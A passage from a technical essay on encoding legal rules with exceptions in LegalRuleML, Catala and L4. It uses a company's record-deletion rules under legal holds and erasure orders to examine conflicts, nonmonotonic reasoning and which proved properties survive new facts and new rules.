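</lrml:PrescriptiveStatement>

<lrml:PrescriptiveStatement key="r2">
  <ruleml:if> record(X), approved(X) </ruleml:if>
  <ruleml:then><lrml:Permission> delete(X) </lrml:Permission></ruleml:then>
</lrml:PrescriptiveStatement>

<lrml:PrescriptiveStatement key="r3">
  <ruleml:if> record(X), hold(X) </ruleml:if>
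  <ruleml:then><lrml:Prohibition> delete(X) </lrml:Prohibition></ruleml:then>
</lrml:PrescriptiveStatement>
```

A valid file needs more tags. For example, it spells out `record(X)` as an element containing a relation and a variable.

In each `Override`, `over` names the stronger rule and `under` the weaker one. *Defeasibility*, Athan's draft module of the format's grammar, also allows an `Override` wherever a simple statement can appear, including inside an "if, then" formula. A drafter could use this to write a priority that holds only under some condition.

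A rule in LegalRuleML can be strict, defeasible or a defeater, as in defeasible logic. An author can state this strength inside the rule, where it applies everywhere, or in a separate `Context` block, where it applies only in that context. The same rule can therefore be strict in one jurisdiction and defeasible in another.

The deontic elements are `Obligation`, `Prohibition`, `Permission` and `Right`, and each can name the person it binds or benefits. They appear in the conclusions of prescriptive statements, which regulate behaviour. Constitutive statements define terms, so their conclusions can't be deontic. The company could use a constitutive statement to define a legal hold as either a flag in the database or an email from the legal department.

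A `SuborderList` has the same function as the compensation operator ⊗. Each duty in the list arises when the agent has violated all the duties before it. Statutes often use one penalty for many prohibitions, so an author can also write the penalty as a separate statement and link it to each rule it enforces.

**Alternative interpretations.** An `Alternatives` element groups rival formalisations of one provision, and a `Context` selects among them. OASIS gives the example of a Bologna Tribunal case about a maternity benefit for freelancers. The statute set the benefit as a share of the income "earned and reported for tax purposes" in the second year before the application. Italian taxpayers reported income the year after they earned it, so no income was both earned and reported in the same year, and a literal encoding would never award anything. The freelancer applied in 1998 and wanted to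 use the income earned in 1996, while the employer wanted to use the income reported in 1996, which was earned in 1995. The judge agreed with the freelancer. The file records all three readings, who proposed each one, and which one the judge chose. The company could likewise record two readings of r1, one that covers backup copies and one that doesn't.

### What the standard leaves to the reasoning engine

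To conform to the standard, a file must have the right XML structure, unique keys and well-formed references, and software must handle such files. The conformance conditions don't specify what conclusions software should draw. The specification describes defeasible reasoning as sceptical, but only in a chapter that OASIS labels non-normative (non-binding). Two conforming engines can therefore handle ambiguity or team defeat differently. The conformance conditions also allow two rules to override each other, which defeasible logic forbids.

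Checking a file's structure also can't reveal a mistranslation, and the specification itself seems to contain one. Under section 29 of the Australian credit Act, the criminal penalty for lending without a licence is 200 penalty units, two years in prison, or both. The markup puts these three options in a `SuborderList`. Under the specification's definition of such a list, the offender faces prison only after failing to pay, whereas the Act allows prison from the start.

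A LegalRuleML file must be translated before an engine can run it. *Enabling Reasoning with LegalRuleML* (Lam and Hashmi, 2017) translates it into modal defeasible logic, which is related to the deontic logic described in the previous section. Rule strengths become the three kinds of arrow, deontic elements become operators such as O, and overrides become priorities.

The rules for the sample contract form a chain of exceptions like r1 to r3. Special orders get no discount, but premium customers do, unless the goods are in a promotion. An engine for this logic grants the discount on a premium customer's special order and withdraws it if the goods turn out to be in a promotion. The first rule doesn't quite match the contract, because clause 3.2 puts a 5% surcharge on special orders and doesn't mention a discount. A reviewer could spot the difference by following a link from the rule to the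 clause.

If the company adds r4 with an `Override` over r1 only, the file is valid but doesn't rank r3 against r4. For a record under both a hold and an erasure order, defeasible logic derives neither duty from the file, while default logic produces two extensions from the same file.

### Catala: exceptions in the order of the statute

Catala is a programming language with a fixed meaning for exceptions, so the result does not depend on which engine runs the rules. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (*Catala*, 2021) designed it with lawyers for laws that define how to calculate an amount, such as a tax or a benefit.

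In Catala, a programmer copies each paragraph of the statute into the file and writes the code for it directly underneath, an old technique called literate programming. It suits statutes because they usually give the general rule first and the exceptions later, while conventional programs often have to test for the special cases first. Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, lets people who sell their main home exclude the gain from their income. Paragraph (b)(1) caps the exclusion at $250,000, and paragraph (b)(2)(A) raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples. The code under (b)(2)(A) defines the cap a second time, marked with the word `exception`, and leaves the first definition unchanged.

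The compiler, the program that translates Catala into other programming languages, gathers all the definitions of a variable into a *default term*:

⟨e₁, …, eₙ | condition :- value⟩

Here e₁ to eₙ are exceptions, and each is a default term that can have exceptions of its own. The program evaluates the exceptions first, with four possible outcomes:

1. If no exception applies and the condition is true, the result is the value.
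2. If no exception applies and the condition is false, the result is empty. An exception with an empty result does not apply.
3. If exactly one exception applies, the result is the value of that exception, and the program ignores the condition.
4. If two or more exceptions apply, the program reports a conflict and stops.

In Catala, each exception names the definition it overrides, so the priorities form a tree that is fixed before the program runs. Catala's designers started from prioritised default logic, where the program compares priorities as it runs. They found that this made the language nearly impossible to explain and the proofs very hard, and that the statutes they examined didn't need it. The drawback of a fixed tree is that a general principle such as "the higher law wins" can't set priorities at run time, so the programmer has to apply it while writing the tree.

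### A conflict error for the disputed record

With r4 included, the deletion rules become:

```
label r1 definition verdict equals Forbidden

label r2 exception r1 definition verdict
  under condition approved consequence equals Permitted

label r3 exception r2 definition verdict
  under condition hold consequence equals Forbidden

label r4 exception r1 definition verdict
  under condition ordered consequence equals Required
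```

The compiler turns them into a single default term:

⟨ ⟨ ⟨ | hold :- Forbidden⟩ | approved :- Permitted⟩, ⟨ | ordered :- Required⟩ | true :- Forbidden⟩

Suppose a record is under both a hold and an erasure order. The innermost term, r3, gives *Forbidden*. It is the only exception to r2, so the term for r2 also gives *Forbidden*, whether or not the owner has approved. The term for r4 gives *Required*. Both r2 and r4 are exceptions to r1, so two exceptions apply and the program stops with a conflict error. The error message shows where the conflicting definitions are in the file, so the company can see which two rules its lawyers have to rank.

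This encoding also reports a spurious conflict. If a court has ordered a deletion, the owner has approved it, and there is no hold, r2 gives *Permitted* and r4 gives *Required*. The program stops, although both rules allow the deletion. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2024) points out that two exceptions at the same level conflict even if they give the same result. Making r4 an exception to r2 instead of to r1 solves the problem. A court order then takes precedence over the owner's approval, and r4 still applies without the owner's approval because the program evaluates exceptions before conditions. The only remaining conflict is the real one between r3 and r4.

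For a guard on a database, an error is better than the weak permission that defeasible logic gives. The company still has to program the guard to refuse the deletion and alert someone when it gets an error. A conflict also stops the whole program, so if the guard checked a thousand records in one run, a conflict over one record would hold up the rest.

Catala programs also stop if they need an input that nobody has supplied. In default logic, r2 can permit a deletion when no premise mentions a hold, but a Catala program needs a "yes" or "no" value from the database. That value may still be wrong if nobody has entered the hold.

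### Can lawyers check the code?

Merigoux and colleagues report that lawyers in French administrations write a detailed specification of the law, and that programmers often work from it without consulting the statute. Programmers there described spending hours on the phone with lawyers to resolve ambiguities. Merigoux and colleagues propose that a lawyer and a programmer write the code together. Four two-hour sessions of this kind covered about 15% of Section 121, including its most common exceptions.

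Merigoux and colleagues also tested whether lawyers could read the code. Eighteen French law students with no programming experience studied the code for the first paragraph of Section 121, in which the researchers had deliberately reversed a comparison sign. After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law said, but only two of them had spotted the error. The researchers found this very encouraging after a two-hour course, though the other five were ready to certify an incorrect program with the law printed beside it.

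Merigoux and colleagues encoded the French family benefits, which are spread over 27 articles of the Social Security Code, and compared their program with the code behind a government simulator. They found that the simulator applied an income cap to families with one child in overseas territories, where the law has no such cap. Its maintainers corrected the error.

### What has been proved and what has been tested

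Merigoux and colleagues used F*, a system for writing machine-checked proofs, to verify the most delicate step of the compiler, which turns default terms into ordinary code that signals errors through exceptions in the programming sense. They proved that if a default term evaluates to some value, the translated code evaluates to the translation of that value. The proof took one person-month and about 3,500 lines. While working on it, they discovered that the theorem they had first intended to prove was false, so they proved a weaker one.

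The proof doesn't cover every feature of the language, and the compiler doesn't run the verified code. Instead, about 100 of the compiler's roughly 13,000 lines implement the same step separately, and the developers compared them with the verified version by eye. Goutagny and colleagues later found a bug outside the verified code that sometimes made programs compiled to Python round numbers differently from Catala's own interpreter.

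A correct compiler also preserves any conflicts in the rules it compiles. Goutagny and colleagues built CUTECat to find these conflicts by generating test cases automatically. It runs a Catala program on one case and records each condition that affected the result. It then reverses the last of these conditions, uses a solver to find a case that fits the changed conditions, and runs the program again, repeating this until it has tried every path. In the corrected deletion rules, approval makes no difference once a hold or an order applies. Five tests therefore cover all eight combinations of approval, hold and order, and one of them produces the conflict.

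The largest experiment used the French housing benefit for tenants, which is part of a Catala codebase of 19,655 lines, including the text of the law. CUTECat generated 186,390 tests in 6 hours and 37 minutes and found one conflict. The law has one rule for people who share a flat and another for people who rent a single room, and both apply to people who share a rented room. A Catala developer had already noticed this while writing the code and had asked the authorities which rule should take precedence. The authorities thought the case was unlikely to arise and gave no answer.

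Finding one conflict in a mature program gives little indication of how many CUTECat would miss, so the researchers inserted 20 errors into a smaller version of the same program, for example by deleting or duplicating exceptions. CUTECat found all 20, taking about half a second each on average. This is good evidence that it can find errors in the structure of exceptions. Errors that depend on dates or lists are harder to find because CUTECat only partly supports these and may miss some paths that involve them.

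CUTECat looks for run-time errors, and a permitted deletion under a legal hold isn't one. But the company could make it one by adding a variable that is defined in every case except this one, and CUTECat would then report a missing definition. If CUTECat searched every path and found no such error, that would be strong evidence that the rules never permit a deletion under a legal hold. It would not be a certificate, because the result depends on CUTECat and its solver working correctly.

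The proof in F* is about the compiler, so it can't certify a particular rule set either. Goutagny and colleagues note that earlier proof methods for default logic deal with logical formulas, not with the numbers and data structures in Catala programs. In 2024, Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux formalised date arithmetic and showed how to detect ambiguous date calculations without running the program. Goutagny and colleagues suggest building on this work to improve CUTECat's support for dates.

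### L4: the same exceptions in two logics

L4, a language from Singapore Management University, lets users state a property and have a solver prove it for all cases. *Automating Defeasible Reasoning in Law* (Lim, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) defines how a computer should treat two phrases from legal drafting, "subject to" and "despite". If rule r1 is subject to rule r2, r2 takes precedence. Writing "despite r1" in r2 has the same effect without changing the text of r1.

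The L4 compiler removes these phrases by adding the negated conditions of the stronger rule to the weaker one. The deletion rules become ordinary formulas of classical logic:

- **r3**: record ∧ hold → forbidden
- **r2**: record ∧ approved ∧ ¬hold → permitted
- **r1**: record ∧ ¬(approved ∧ ¬hold) → forbidden

McCarthy objected to this kind of rewriting when people had to do it by hand. Here the compiler does it, and the lawyers keep working with the short rules. The compiler also stops when priorities are circular, because it can't put the rules in order. In an example about speed limits, the highway rule overrides the workday rule, the sports car rule overrides the highway rule, and the workday rule overrides the sports car rule.

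The formulas say when deletion is permitted, but not that it is permitted *only* then. L4 therefore adds an *inversion formula* for each conclusion, which states that the conclusion holds only if the conditions of some rule for it hold. Since r2 is the only rule that permits deletion, its inversion formula is:

permitted → record ∧ approved ∧ ¬hold

It follows that hold → ¬permitted, so the solver can prove, for every record at once, that deletion is never permitted under a legal hold. Although the logic is monotonic, a new rule that permits deletion would change the inversion formula, and the proof might then fail.

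The company could also use the solver to try to prove that deletion is never both forbidden and required. With r4 in the rule set, the proof fails, and the solver can return a counterexample in which a record is under both a hold and an erasure order. The company would learn of the conflict before any such record existed.

Lim and colleagues also translate the rules into answer set programming, with different results. There, two rules with opposite conclusions can both be in force unless a phrase such as "subject to" links them. The program for the disputed record has a single answer set, in which deletion is both forbidden and required. The program in the section on default logic had two answer sets because its r3 and r4 blocked each other.

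The meaning of "despite" also changes. In the answer set version, a stronger rule cancels a weaker one as soon as the stronger rule's conditions hold, even if a third rule has defeated the stronger rule. If r3 only cancelled the owner's approval and did not forbid anything itself, the classical version would restore r1's ban on deleting an approved record under a hold. In the answer set version, r2 would still cancel r1, and nothing would forbid the deletion. The order of the names is also reversed, so "r2 despite r1" in the L4 language means that r2 wins, but `despite(r2, r1)` in the answer set program means that r1 wins.

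In 2022, the L4 software included only the classical translation shown above, and the researchers wrote the answer set programs by hand. That version also had no deontic logic and treated "forbidden" and "permitted" as ordinary predicates, so unlike LegalRuleML, it had no built-in way to represent a violation or the duty that follows from one.

| Language | What a machine can check | Record under a hold and an erasure order |
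|---|---|---|
| LegalRuleML | The structure of the file; conclusions only after translation for an engine | Depends on the engine |
| Catala, with CUTECat | Circular definitions, missing cases and conflicts between exceptions | Conflict error |
| L4, classical version | Circular priorities, and properties that the user states, for all cases | Counterexample to "never both forbidden and required" |
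| L4, answer set version | Which rules are in force for given facts | Both forbidden and required |

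## Which conclusions survive when new facts arrive

Even a company that never changes its rule set gets new facts every day. Owners approve deletions, lawyers impose holds, and lawsuits end. In a nonmonotonic logic, any of these facts may remove a conclusion that the guard on the database has already drawn, so it may seem that nobody can prove anything lasting about r1 to r3. But consider the claim used earlier to explain certificates:

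*For every set of facts about approvals and legal holds that puts x under a hold, r1 to r3 do not permit deleting x.*

This conclusion is a statement about a finite rule set, not one derived within the logic from today's facts. It holds for every possible set of facts, including those that have not yet arrived. Its proof uses ordinary mathematical reasoning, which is monotonic. If a hold arrives tomorrow, a different case of the proof applies to the record, but the proof remains valid.

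### A proof for every set of facts

The table in the first section proved the claim by checking the four combinations of approval and hold, and defeasible deontic logic gives the same verdicts. If the facts can leave a condition unmentioned as well as affirm or deny it, there are nine combinations. But in defeasible deontic logic, r2 applies only if approval is provable, and r3 applies only if a hold is provable. Denying a condition therefore has the same effect as not mentioning it, so the four cases cover all nine.

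The claim restricts the facts to holds and approvals. Default logic allows any formula as a fact, so without this restriction somebody could enter ¬*forbidden*, and the permission would follow despite the hold. A certificate therefore has to state which facts may vary, and the company has to prevent anyone from entering verdicts as facts.

Each yes-or-no condition that can affect a verdict doubles the number of cases for that verdict. Rules r1 to r3 apply to each record separately, so four cases cover a database of any size. If another rule extended a hold on one record to the whole household, a household with ten records would have twenty conditions and about a million cases.

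A shorter proof does not need the count. Whenever x is under a hold, r3 applies and no rule beats it, so the ban is provable. This proof does not use approval, and it would be just as short with forty conditions, as long as no rule beat r3.

### Cut, cautious monotonicity and rational monotonicity

A new fact may change the verdict on a particular record, even though the theorem still holds. Suppose the guard stores its verdicts and queues the permitted deletions to run at night. If a fact arrives in the afternoon, the guard could recompute every verdict, but it would take less computation to identify which ones it can keep.

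In *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990), Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor set out to classify nonmonotonic logics by the properties they have instead of by their lack of monotonicity. They write α |~ β for "if α, normally β". The examples below assume that approved records are normally free of holds and may normally be deleted.

- **Cut**: if α ∧ β |~ γ and α |~ β, then α |~ γ. If approved records without a hold may normally be deleted, and approved records normally have no hold, then approved records may normally be deleted.
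- **Cautious monotonicity**: if α |~ β and α |~ γ, then α ∧ β |~ γ. If the legal department confirms that an approved record has no hold, the permission to delete it remains.
- **Rational monotonicity**: if α |~ γ, and α |~ ¬β does not hold, then α ∧ β |~ γ. If nothing suggests that approved records are normally not from 2019, the permission remains when the record turns out to be from 2019.

Cut and cautious monotonicity together mean that if α |~ β, then α and α ∧ β have exactly the same consequences. Confirming something the guard had already inferred therefore neither removes nor adds verdicts. None of the three properties preserves the permission when an approved record turns out to have a hold, because approved records normally have no hold.

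Under the Cut rule, a conclusion is no less secure than the assumptions behind it. Kraus and colleagues note that this fails if "normally" means "with a probability above some threshold". With a threshold of 95%, for example, if 96% of approved records have no hold and 96% of those are safe to delete, both presumptions pass, but as few as about 92% of approved records may be safe to delete. A company that sets an error tolerance for its presumptions therefore can't chain them together without checking the combined error.

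### Ranking situations by normality

Kraus and colleagues explain these properties by ranking situations from more to less normal. In their models, α |~ β holds if β is true in all the most normal situations in which α is true. One ranking that fits r1 to r3 is:

| Level | Situations for a customer record |
|---|---|
| 0, most normal | No approval, no hold, deletion forbidden |
| 1 | Approval only, deletion permitted; or hold only, deletion forbidden |
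| 2 | Approval and hold, deletion forbidden |
| 3 | Every situation with a different verdict |

If a reasoner knows only that x is a customer record, it concludes from the situations on level 0 that deletion is forbidden. If it then learns that the owner has approved, none of those situations fit the facts. The most normal situations that do fit are on level 1, where deletion is permitted. If it also learns of a hold, only situations on level 2 fit, and deletion is forbidden again.

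The reasoner draws its conclusions from the most normal situations that fit the known facts. If a new fact is true in all of these situations, they remain the most normal ones that fit, so no conclusion changes, as cautious monotonicity requires. If the fact is true in only some of them, the reasoner continues with those, and every earlier conclusion still holds, as rational monotonicity requires. Conclusions can be lost only when the new fact rules out all of the situations the reasoner was considering.

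The argument for rational monotonicity depends on ranking situations in levels. The models of Kraus and colleagues also allow situations that cannot be compared with each other, and then rational monotonicity can fail while cut and cautious monotonicity still hold. Kraus and colleagues proved that a set of "normally" statements obeys system P, which consists of cut, cautious monotonicity and four other rules, exactly when one of their models generates it.

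They think that any rational reasoner should accept rational monotonicity as well. This is attractive for a ban, since r1 should still apply to a record from 2019. It is riskier for a permission, because r2 would extend to children's records if nothing marks them as unusual, even if nobody has considered whether the owner may approve deleting them.

System P has the opposite fault of drawing too few conclusions. It accepts a statement only if the statement is true in every model that fits the rules, and some of those models treat records from 2019 as exceptional. System P therefore cannot derive "deleting a customer record from 2019 is normally forbidden" from "deleting a customer record is normally forbidden". Kraus and colleagues give a similar example and say that the conclusion should follow. A guard that blocked a deletion only when it could prove the ban would allow the 2019 record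 to be deleted, even though no rule mentions the year.

A weaker property, *negation rationality*, requires that if α |~ γ, then γ must survive learning β or survive learning ¬β. This rules out conclusions that rest only on ignorance. McCarthy's circumscription can violate it. Suppose a reasoner assumes that there are as few legal holds as possible, and assumes nothing about which records are on the litigation list. It concludes that record A has no hold. If it then learns that A is under a hold if and only if A is on the list, it must give up this conclusion, because A may be on the list. It must also give up the conclusion if it learns instead that A is under a hold if and only if A is *not* on the list, because A may be off the list. One of these two statements must be true, so the original conclusion depended on not knowing which.

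### Where confirming a conclusion causes trouble

Kraus and colleagues regard cut and cautious monotonicity as part of the minimum for calling a system a logic. They also report a result by David Makinson that default logic satisfies cut but not always cautious monotonicity, even if all defaults are normal. Two defaults about an archive show how this happens:

- archived : hold / hold
- hold ∨ audit : ¬hold / ¬hold

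The first default lets us presume that an archived record is under a legal hold. The second lets us presume that a record frozen for a legal hold or a tax audit has no hold, because most freezes come from audits. If we know only that a record is archived, only the first default can apply initially. It yields *hold*, which blocks the second default, so there is one extension, and it contains both *hold* and *hold ∨ audit*.

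Now a clerk confirms that the record is frozen for one reason or the other, and enters *hold ∨ audit* as a fact. A sceptical reasoner had already derived this, but entering it as a fact allows the second default to apply first. This produces another extension, which contains ¬*hold*, so the reasoner no longer concludes that there is a hold.

Answer set programs can go wrong in the same way. Turner, in *Order-Consistent Programs are Cautiously Monotonic*, gives a three-rule program by Jürgen Dix, which could describe how the company handles requests to delete:

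```
forbidden :- not permitted.
permitted :- escalated, not forbidden.
escalated :- forbidden.
```

The only answer set contains *forbidden* and *escalated*. If the system logs the escalation and later reads the log entry as a fact, a second answer set appears, containing *permitted* and *escalated*. A guard that blocks the deletion only when *forbidden* is in every answer set would then allow it.

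If a guard permits an action only when every answer set of its program permits it, adding one of the program's conclusions as a fact cannot create a new permission. The old answer sets all remain, so the addition can remove conclusions but not create them. This property, called Cut, holds for all such programs.

Turner proved that if a program is *order-consistent*, adding a fact that belongs to every answer set leaves all the answer sets unchanged. A finite program is order-consistent if no atom depends on itself through an odd number of `not`s. In the example, *forbidden* depends on the absence of *permitted*, which depends on *escalated*, which depends on *forbidden*. That loop contains one `not`, so the program is not order-consistent. François Fages had already proved that every order-consistent program has at least one answer set.

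The answer set program for r1 to r4 in the section on default logic passes the test. Its only loop runs from *forbidden* to *required* and back through two `not`s. The on-call rota for Ana, Ben and Chloe, written as a program, fails because its loop goes through three `not`s. Software can find such loops without any facts about records, so the company can run the test once, before deploying the agent.

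### Choosing which facts must be harmless

Cautious monotonicity protects conclusions only against facts that the guard already expected. In a safety rule, conclusions often need to survive unexpected facts of a particular kind. *Restricted Monotonicity* (Lifschitz, 1993) argues that many knowledge representation problems belong to a family of problems with different assumptions. Each added assumption narrows the range of situations described, so more conclusions should be true in all of them. A good formalisation should therefore keep all its conclusions when an assumption of the chosen kind is added, even though the logic as a whole is nonmonotonic.

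Baral, in *Knowledge representation, reasoning and declarative problem solving with Answer sets*, defines restricted monotonicity formally. The definition uses a set P₀ of facts that may be added and a set S₀ of conclusions that matter. A theory T has restricted monotonicity with respect to P₀ and S₀ if, whenever p ⊆ q ⊆ P₀, every conclusion in S₀ that follows from T ∪ p also follows from T ∪ q.

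For the deletion rules, P₀ could be the possible legal holds and S₀ the bans. The property then means that a new hold never removes a ban. Baral presents a theorem by Turner that proves it from the form of the rules. For a single customer record, the answer set program for r1 to r3 reduces to:

```
forbidden :- not approved.
permitted :- approved, not hold.
forbidden :- hold.
```

The theorem applies if the atoms can be divided into two groups so that, in every rule, the conclusion and the plain conditions come from one group and everything after a `not` comes from the other. Here the groups are {*forbidden*, *hold*} and {*permitted*, *approved*}. Adding a fact from one group never removes a conclusion in that group and never creates one in the other. The guard can therefore handle its stored verdicts as follows:

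| New fact | Stored ban | Stored permission |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keep | Recheck |
| Approval | Recheck | Keep |

When a hold ends, the company removes a fact. This reverses the first row, so permissions remain and the guard has to recheck bans. The grouping also works with r4 in the rule set if we group *ordered* and *required* with *permitted* and *approved*.

People who write safety rules can use this as a test. The company wants every hold to make the guard stricter, and the grouping proves that it does. Suppose the rules also let the agent delete the working copy of a record once a hold had caused a sealed copy to be made. *Hold* would then be a plain condition for both a ban and a permission, so no grouping would exist. The failed test would not prove that anything was wrong, but the drafters could use it to find the one rule under which a hold can lead to a deletion.

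It is harder to guarantee that new facts about events over time won't remove earlier conclusions. In *Handling Defeasibilities in Action Domains*, Zhang studied languages that describe actions and their effects. In the simplest of these languages, new information about the starting state removes no conclusion if the rules that link facts have no exceptions and the description does not make the same thing true in one place and false in another. A database in which a hold exists at the start and a lawyer later lifts it breaks the second condition, so Zhang's theorem gives no guarantee for it.

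Zhang found that the same conditions are not enough in richer languages that allow observations at later times. Suppose a record is missing after a clean-up, and the system infers that the clean-up removed it. A later report that the record was already missing beforehand takes away the reason for the inference. Conclusions about who or what caused a loss, which a company needs after an incident, are therefore among the hardest to protect.

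### Facts that are always harmless and conclusions that always last

Some facts might be safe to add whatever the premises, and some conclusions might last whatever arrives. Engelfriet, in *Monotonicity and Persistence in Preferential Logics*, characterised both in 1998 for logics that rank complete descriptions of a situation, called models, and accept whatever is true in all the most preferred models of the premises. Two definitions do most of the work:

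- A formula is *downward persistent* if, whenever it is true in a model, it is true in every more preferred model.
- A formula is *upward persistent* if, whenever it is true in a model, it is true in every less preferred model.

Engelfriet proved that adding a downward persistent formula never removes a conclusion, because the most preferred models of the enlarged premises were already among the most preferred models of the old ones. No added formula can remove an upward persistent conclusion, provided that every model of the premises is either most preferred or less preferred than one that is. If the language can also describe, for each model, exactly that model and those less preferred than it, no other formulas have these guarantees.

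Suppose the company uses circumscription to prefer models with fewer legal holds. A deletion is permitted if it has approval and the record is not under a hold, and forbidden otherwise. Adding the fact "record B is not under a hold" then never removes an earlier conclusion. The conclusions "A or B is under a hold" and "deleting A is forbidden" survive any new fact. "Deleting A is permitted" can be lost, because it depends on the absence of a hold.

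Engelfriet proved that, under the same conditions, a conclusion survives every possible addition to its premises only if it follows from them in classical logic. By the company's new definition, a deletion is forbidden only if the owner has not approved it or there is a hold. The ban now follows only after someone enters one of these facts, so it no longer forbids deletion when nothing is known about approval, as r1 was meant to. If the company also prefers models with fewer approvals, it gets this default ban back, but a later approval can then remove it.

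Drafters therefore have to choose whether each conclusion holds by default or permanently. This is consistent with the proof at the start of the section because that proof allowed only facts about approvals and holds as new information, while Engelfriet's result allows any formula of the language, including "deletion is not forbidden".

In the logics that Engelfriet examined, deciding exactly whether a formula is persistent is no easier than the original reasoning. But a program can quickly check the formula's form, for example whether every mention of `holds` is negated. The check fails to recognize some harmless facts, and the guard then has to recompute. Engelfriet expected theorem provers to save time this way but reported no experiments.

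### Facts that the vocabulary cannot express

All these results assume that somebody can state the new fact in the language of the rules. In the intruder example from the section on open-ended exceptions, if the language has no terms for intrusions or for people in hiding, the database contains only a customer record with no approval and no hold. The guard then forbids the deletion and the intruder gets the addresses, even though the theorem remains true.

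The company could add the missing words, but even a new name can disturb a badly written program. This version of an example from Baral is meant to let a purge start if some record is not under a hold:

```
start_purge :- not hold(X).
hold(r17).
```

The purge does not start if r17 is the only name in the language, but it does if somebody adds a city name such as Leeds, because nothing shows that Leeds is under a hold. Putting `record(X)` before the `not` fixes this. Baral reports a theorem that a program has the same answer sets in every language that contains its rules if each variable in a rule also occurs in one of that rule's plain conditions. The deletion program meets this requirement, so adding names or terms to the language does not change its answer sets.

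If the company introduces the term *intrusion* and records one, every verdict stays the same, because no rule contains the term. System P, by contrast, no longer derives the default ban once any unfamiliar fact is present, whether that fact is an intrusion or the year 2019. Neither approach distinguishes the intrusion, which is relevant, from the year, which is not, and r1 to r3 contain no information that would make this possible.

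The objection therefore does not refute the theorems, but it limits how useful they are. A proof over all sets of facts covers intrusions too, so r1 to r3 will never permit deletion under a hold during one. An intrusion can change a verdict only if the company adds a rule about intrusions, and the proof that no rule beats r3 covers only the old rules.

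## Which proved properties survive when new exceptions are added

A proof that no rule beats r3 fails as soon as somebody adds a rule that does. The same problem seems to threaten every certificate for rules with exceptions:

1. The certificate is about today's rule set, which is r1 to r3 with their priorities.
2. The agent will later run under those rules plus exceptions that nobody knows yet.
3. If a property depends on defeasible rules, some possible exception breaks it.
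4. Therefore the certificate does not cover the system that the company will be running.

The court's erasure order shows how this can happen. Suppose the lawyers decide that r4 beats r3 as well as r1. In defeasible deontic logic, if a record is under both a hold and an order, r4 beats both rules against deletion, so the agent has a duty to delete it. If the owner has also approved, r2 now gives a strong permission to delete, because r4 defeats the rule that used to block r2. The certified property, "deletion is never permitted under a legal hold", is therefore false of the new rule set.

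The first step describes most certificates, but a certificate can cover more than one rule set. The proof in the previous section covered every set of facts about approvals and holds. A proof can likewise cover every rule set formed by making additions of a given kind to rules r1 through r3.

The second step is realistic. Billington, Antoniou and colleagues (1999), in *Revising Nonmonotonic Theories*, observe that developers refine intelligent systems gradually and that their environment often changes. But before a new exception takes effect, the company can rerun the proof on the enlarged rule set and adopt the exception only if the proof succeeds. For r1 to r4, that means checking a table with eight rows. The old certificate lapses, but the agent always runs under a current one. This works only if every change goes through the check, which is hard to ensure when people outside the company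 can add rules or when an order has to take effect within the hour.

### How little it takes to remove a ban

Even if the company promises that no later rule will beat r3, r4 can still cancel the ban as long as no rule against deletion beats r4. As the section on defeasible logic showed, no such rule beats r4 if nobody has ranked r3 against r4, so the ban is then not provable for a record under both a hold and an erasure order.

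A single new rule can block any ban that rests only on defeasible rules. In the basic logic, the defeater ⤳ ¬*forbidden*, added with no conditions and no priorities, would apply to every record, and no existing rule would beat it. *Forbidden* would then not be provable for any record, however many defeasible rules supported it. The third step of the argument is therefore correct about bans if later rules can take any form.

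The promise does ensure that permission to delete a held record stays unprovable. To prove that deletion is permitted or required, a reasoner must show either that r3 does not apply or that a stronger rule defeats it. If the hold is a fact and no later rule beats r3, the reasoner can show neither. A guard that allows deletion only when it can prove that deletion is permitted or required will therefore keep blocking the deletion of held records, even after the company adds r4 without a priority.

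Somebody could still get around the promise with a strict rule, because definite proofs use only facts and strict rules and ignore opposing rules and priorities. If the company adds the strict rule *record*, *ordered* → ¬*forbidden*, the permission for the disputed record becomes definitely provable, and r3 can't block it. Making r3 strict too would secure the ban but leave the permission in place, so the logic would prove both *forbidden* and ¬*forbidden*. The guard would then have to refuse every deletion for which it could prove a ban, whatever else it could prove.

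A later rule can also attack the conditions of r3. No rule can remove a hold that the database supplies as a fact. But if the hold is only presumed because the customer is suing the company, a new rule about small claims could defeat that presumption. r3 would then no longer apply, even though nobody had changed it or added a rule that beats it. Making r3 strict wouldn't prevent this, because, as Governatori and Maher note, strict rules are unequivocally sound only if they rest on definite knowledge.

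### Restrictions on later rules

The company can obtain a certificate that covers future exceptions by restricting the form of later rules and proving the property for every rule set that respects the restriction. Software can enforce the restriction when somebody submits a rule, because it only has to read the rule's conclusion, type and priorities. From here on, we assume that holds are facts and that all later rules are defeasible.

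One restriction allows later rules only to forbid deletion. Each new ban is another rule that conflicts with r2, so the set of permitted deletions can shrink but not grow, and the property "deletion is never permitted under a legal hold" survives. This argument fails if any rule derives a permission from a ban, such as a rule that lets the agent delete the working copy of any record it is forbidden to delete.

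This restriction does not protect claims that something can always be done. At present, the agent may delete any approved record that is not under a hold. A ban on weekend deletions would make that claim false. Enough such bans would leave the agent unable to do anything, and every "never permitted" certificate would still be correct. The restriction also prevents the company from adding r4 in any form, because r4 requires a deletion.

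Whether a property survives also depends on the encoding. In the answer set program from the previous section, the rule for *permitted* has conditions for approvals and holds but not for bans. If the company adds a weekend ban to that program, an approved record without a hold is both forbidden and permitted on a Saturday. The guard must therefore refuse whenever an answer set contains *forbidden*, instead of relying on *permitted* alone.

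The company could instead *protect* r3 by declaring that it beats every later rule for deletion. Since r3 imposes an obligation, it can defeat permissions as well as duties, so the ban under a hold stays provable whatever the company adds. Cedar, a policy language described in the next section, gives all its prohibitions this status. The company can then add r4, which will apply only to records not under a hold. But it will have decided that holds prevail over court orders, perhaps before anyone had considered such orders.

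Protected rules must not conflict with each other, because each would have to override the other. They can conflict even if all of them are prohibitions. For example, a ban on keeping expired customer data amounts to a duty to delete it, so it conflicts with r3 when expired data is under a hold.

A third approach is to bar new rules that draw certain conclusions. The company could reject new rules for or against deletion but still let other staff add rules about refunds or emails. r2 would remain the only rule that conflicts with r3, and deletion would still be forbidden under a hold. But a new rule can affect deletion without mentioning it. For example, if someone adds a rule that presumes the owner's approval after a week without a reply, r2 will permit deletions that r1 used to forbid. To keep all the verdicts on deletion unchanged, the company also has to bar new rules about approvals,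 holds, and anything they depend on.

| Later rules may | No permission or duty to delete under a hold | Provable ban under a hold | Approved deletion without a hold stays permitted | What happens to r4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
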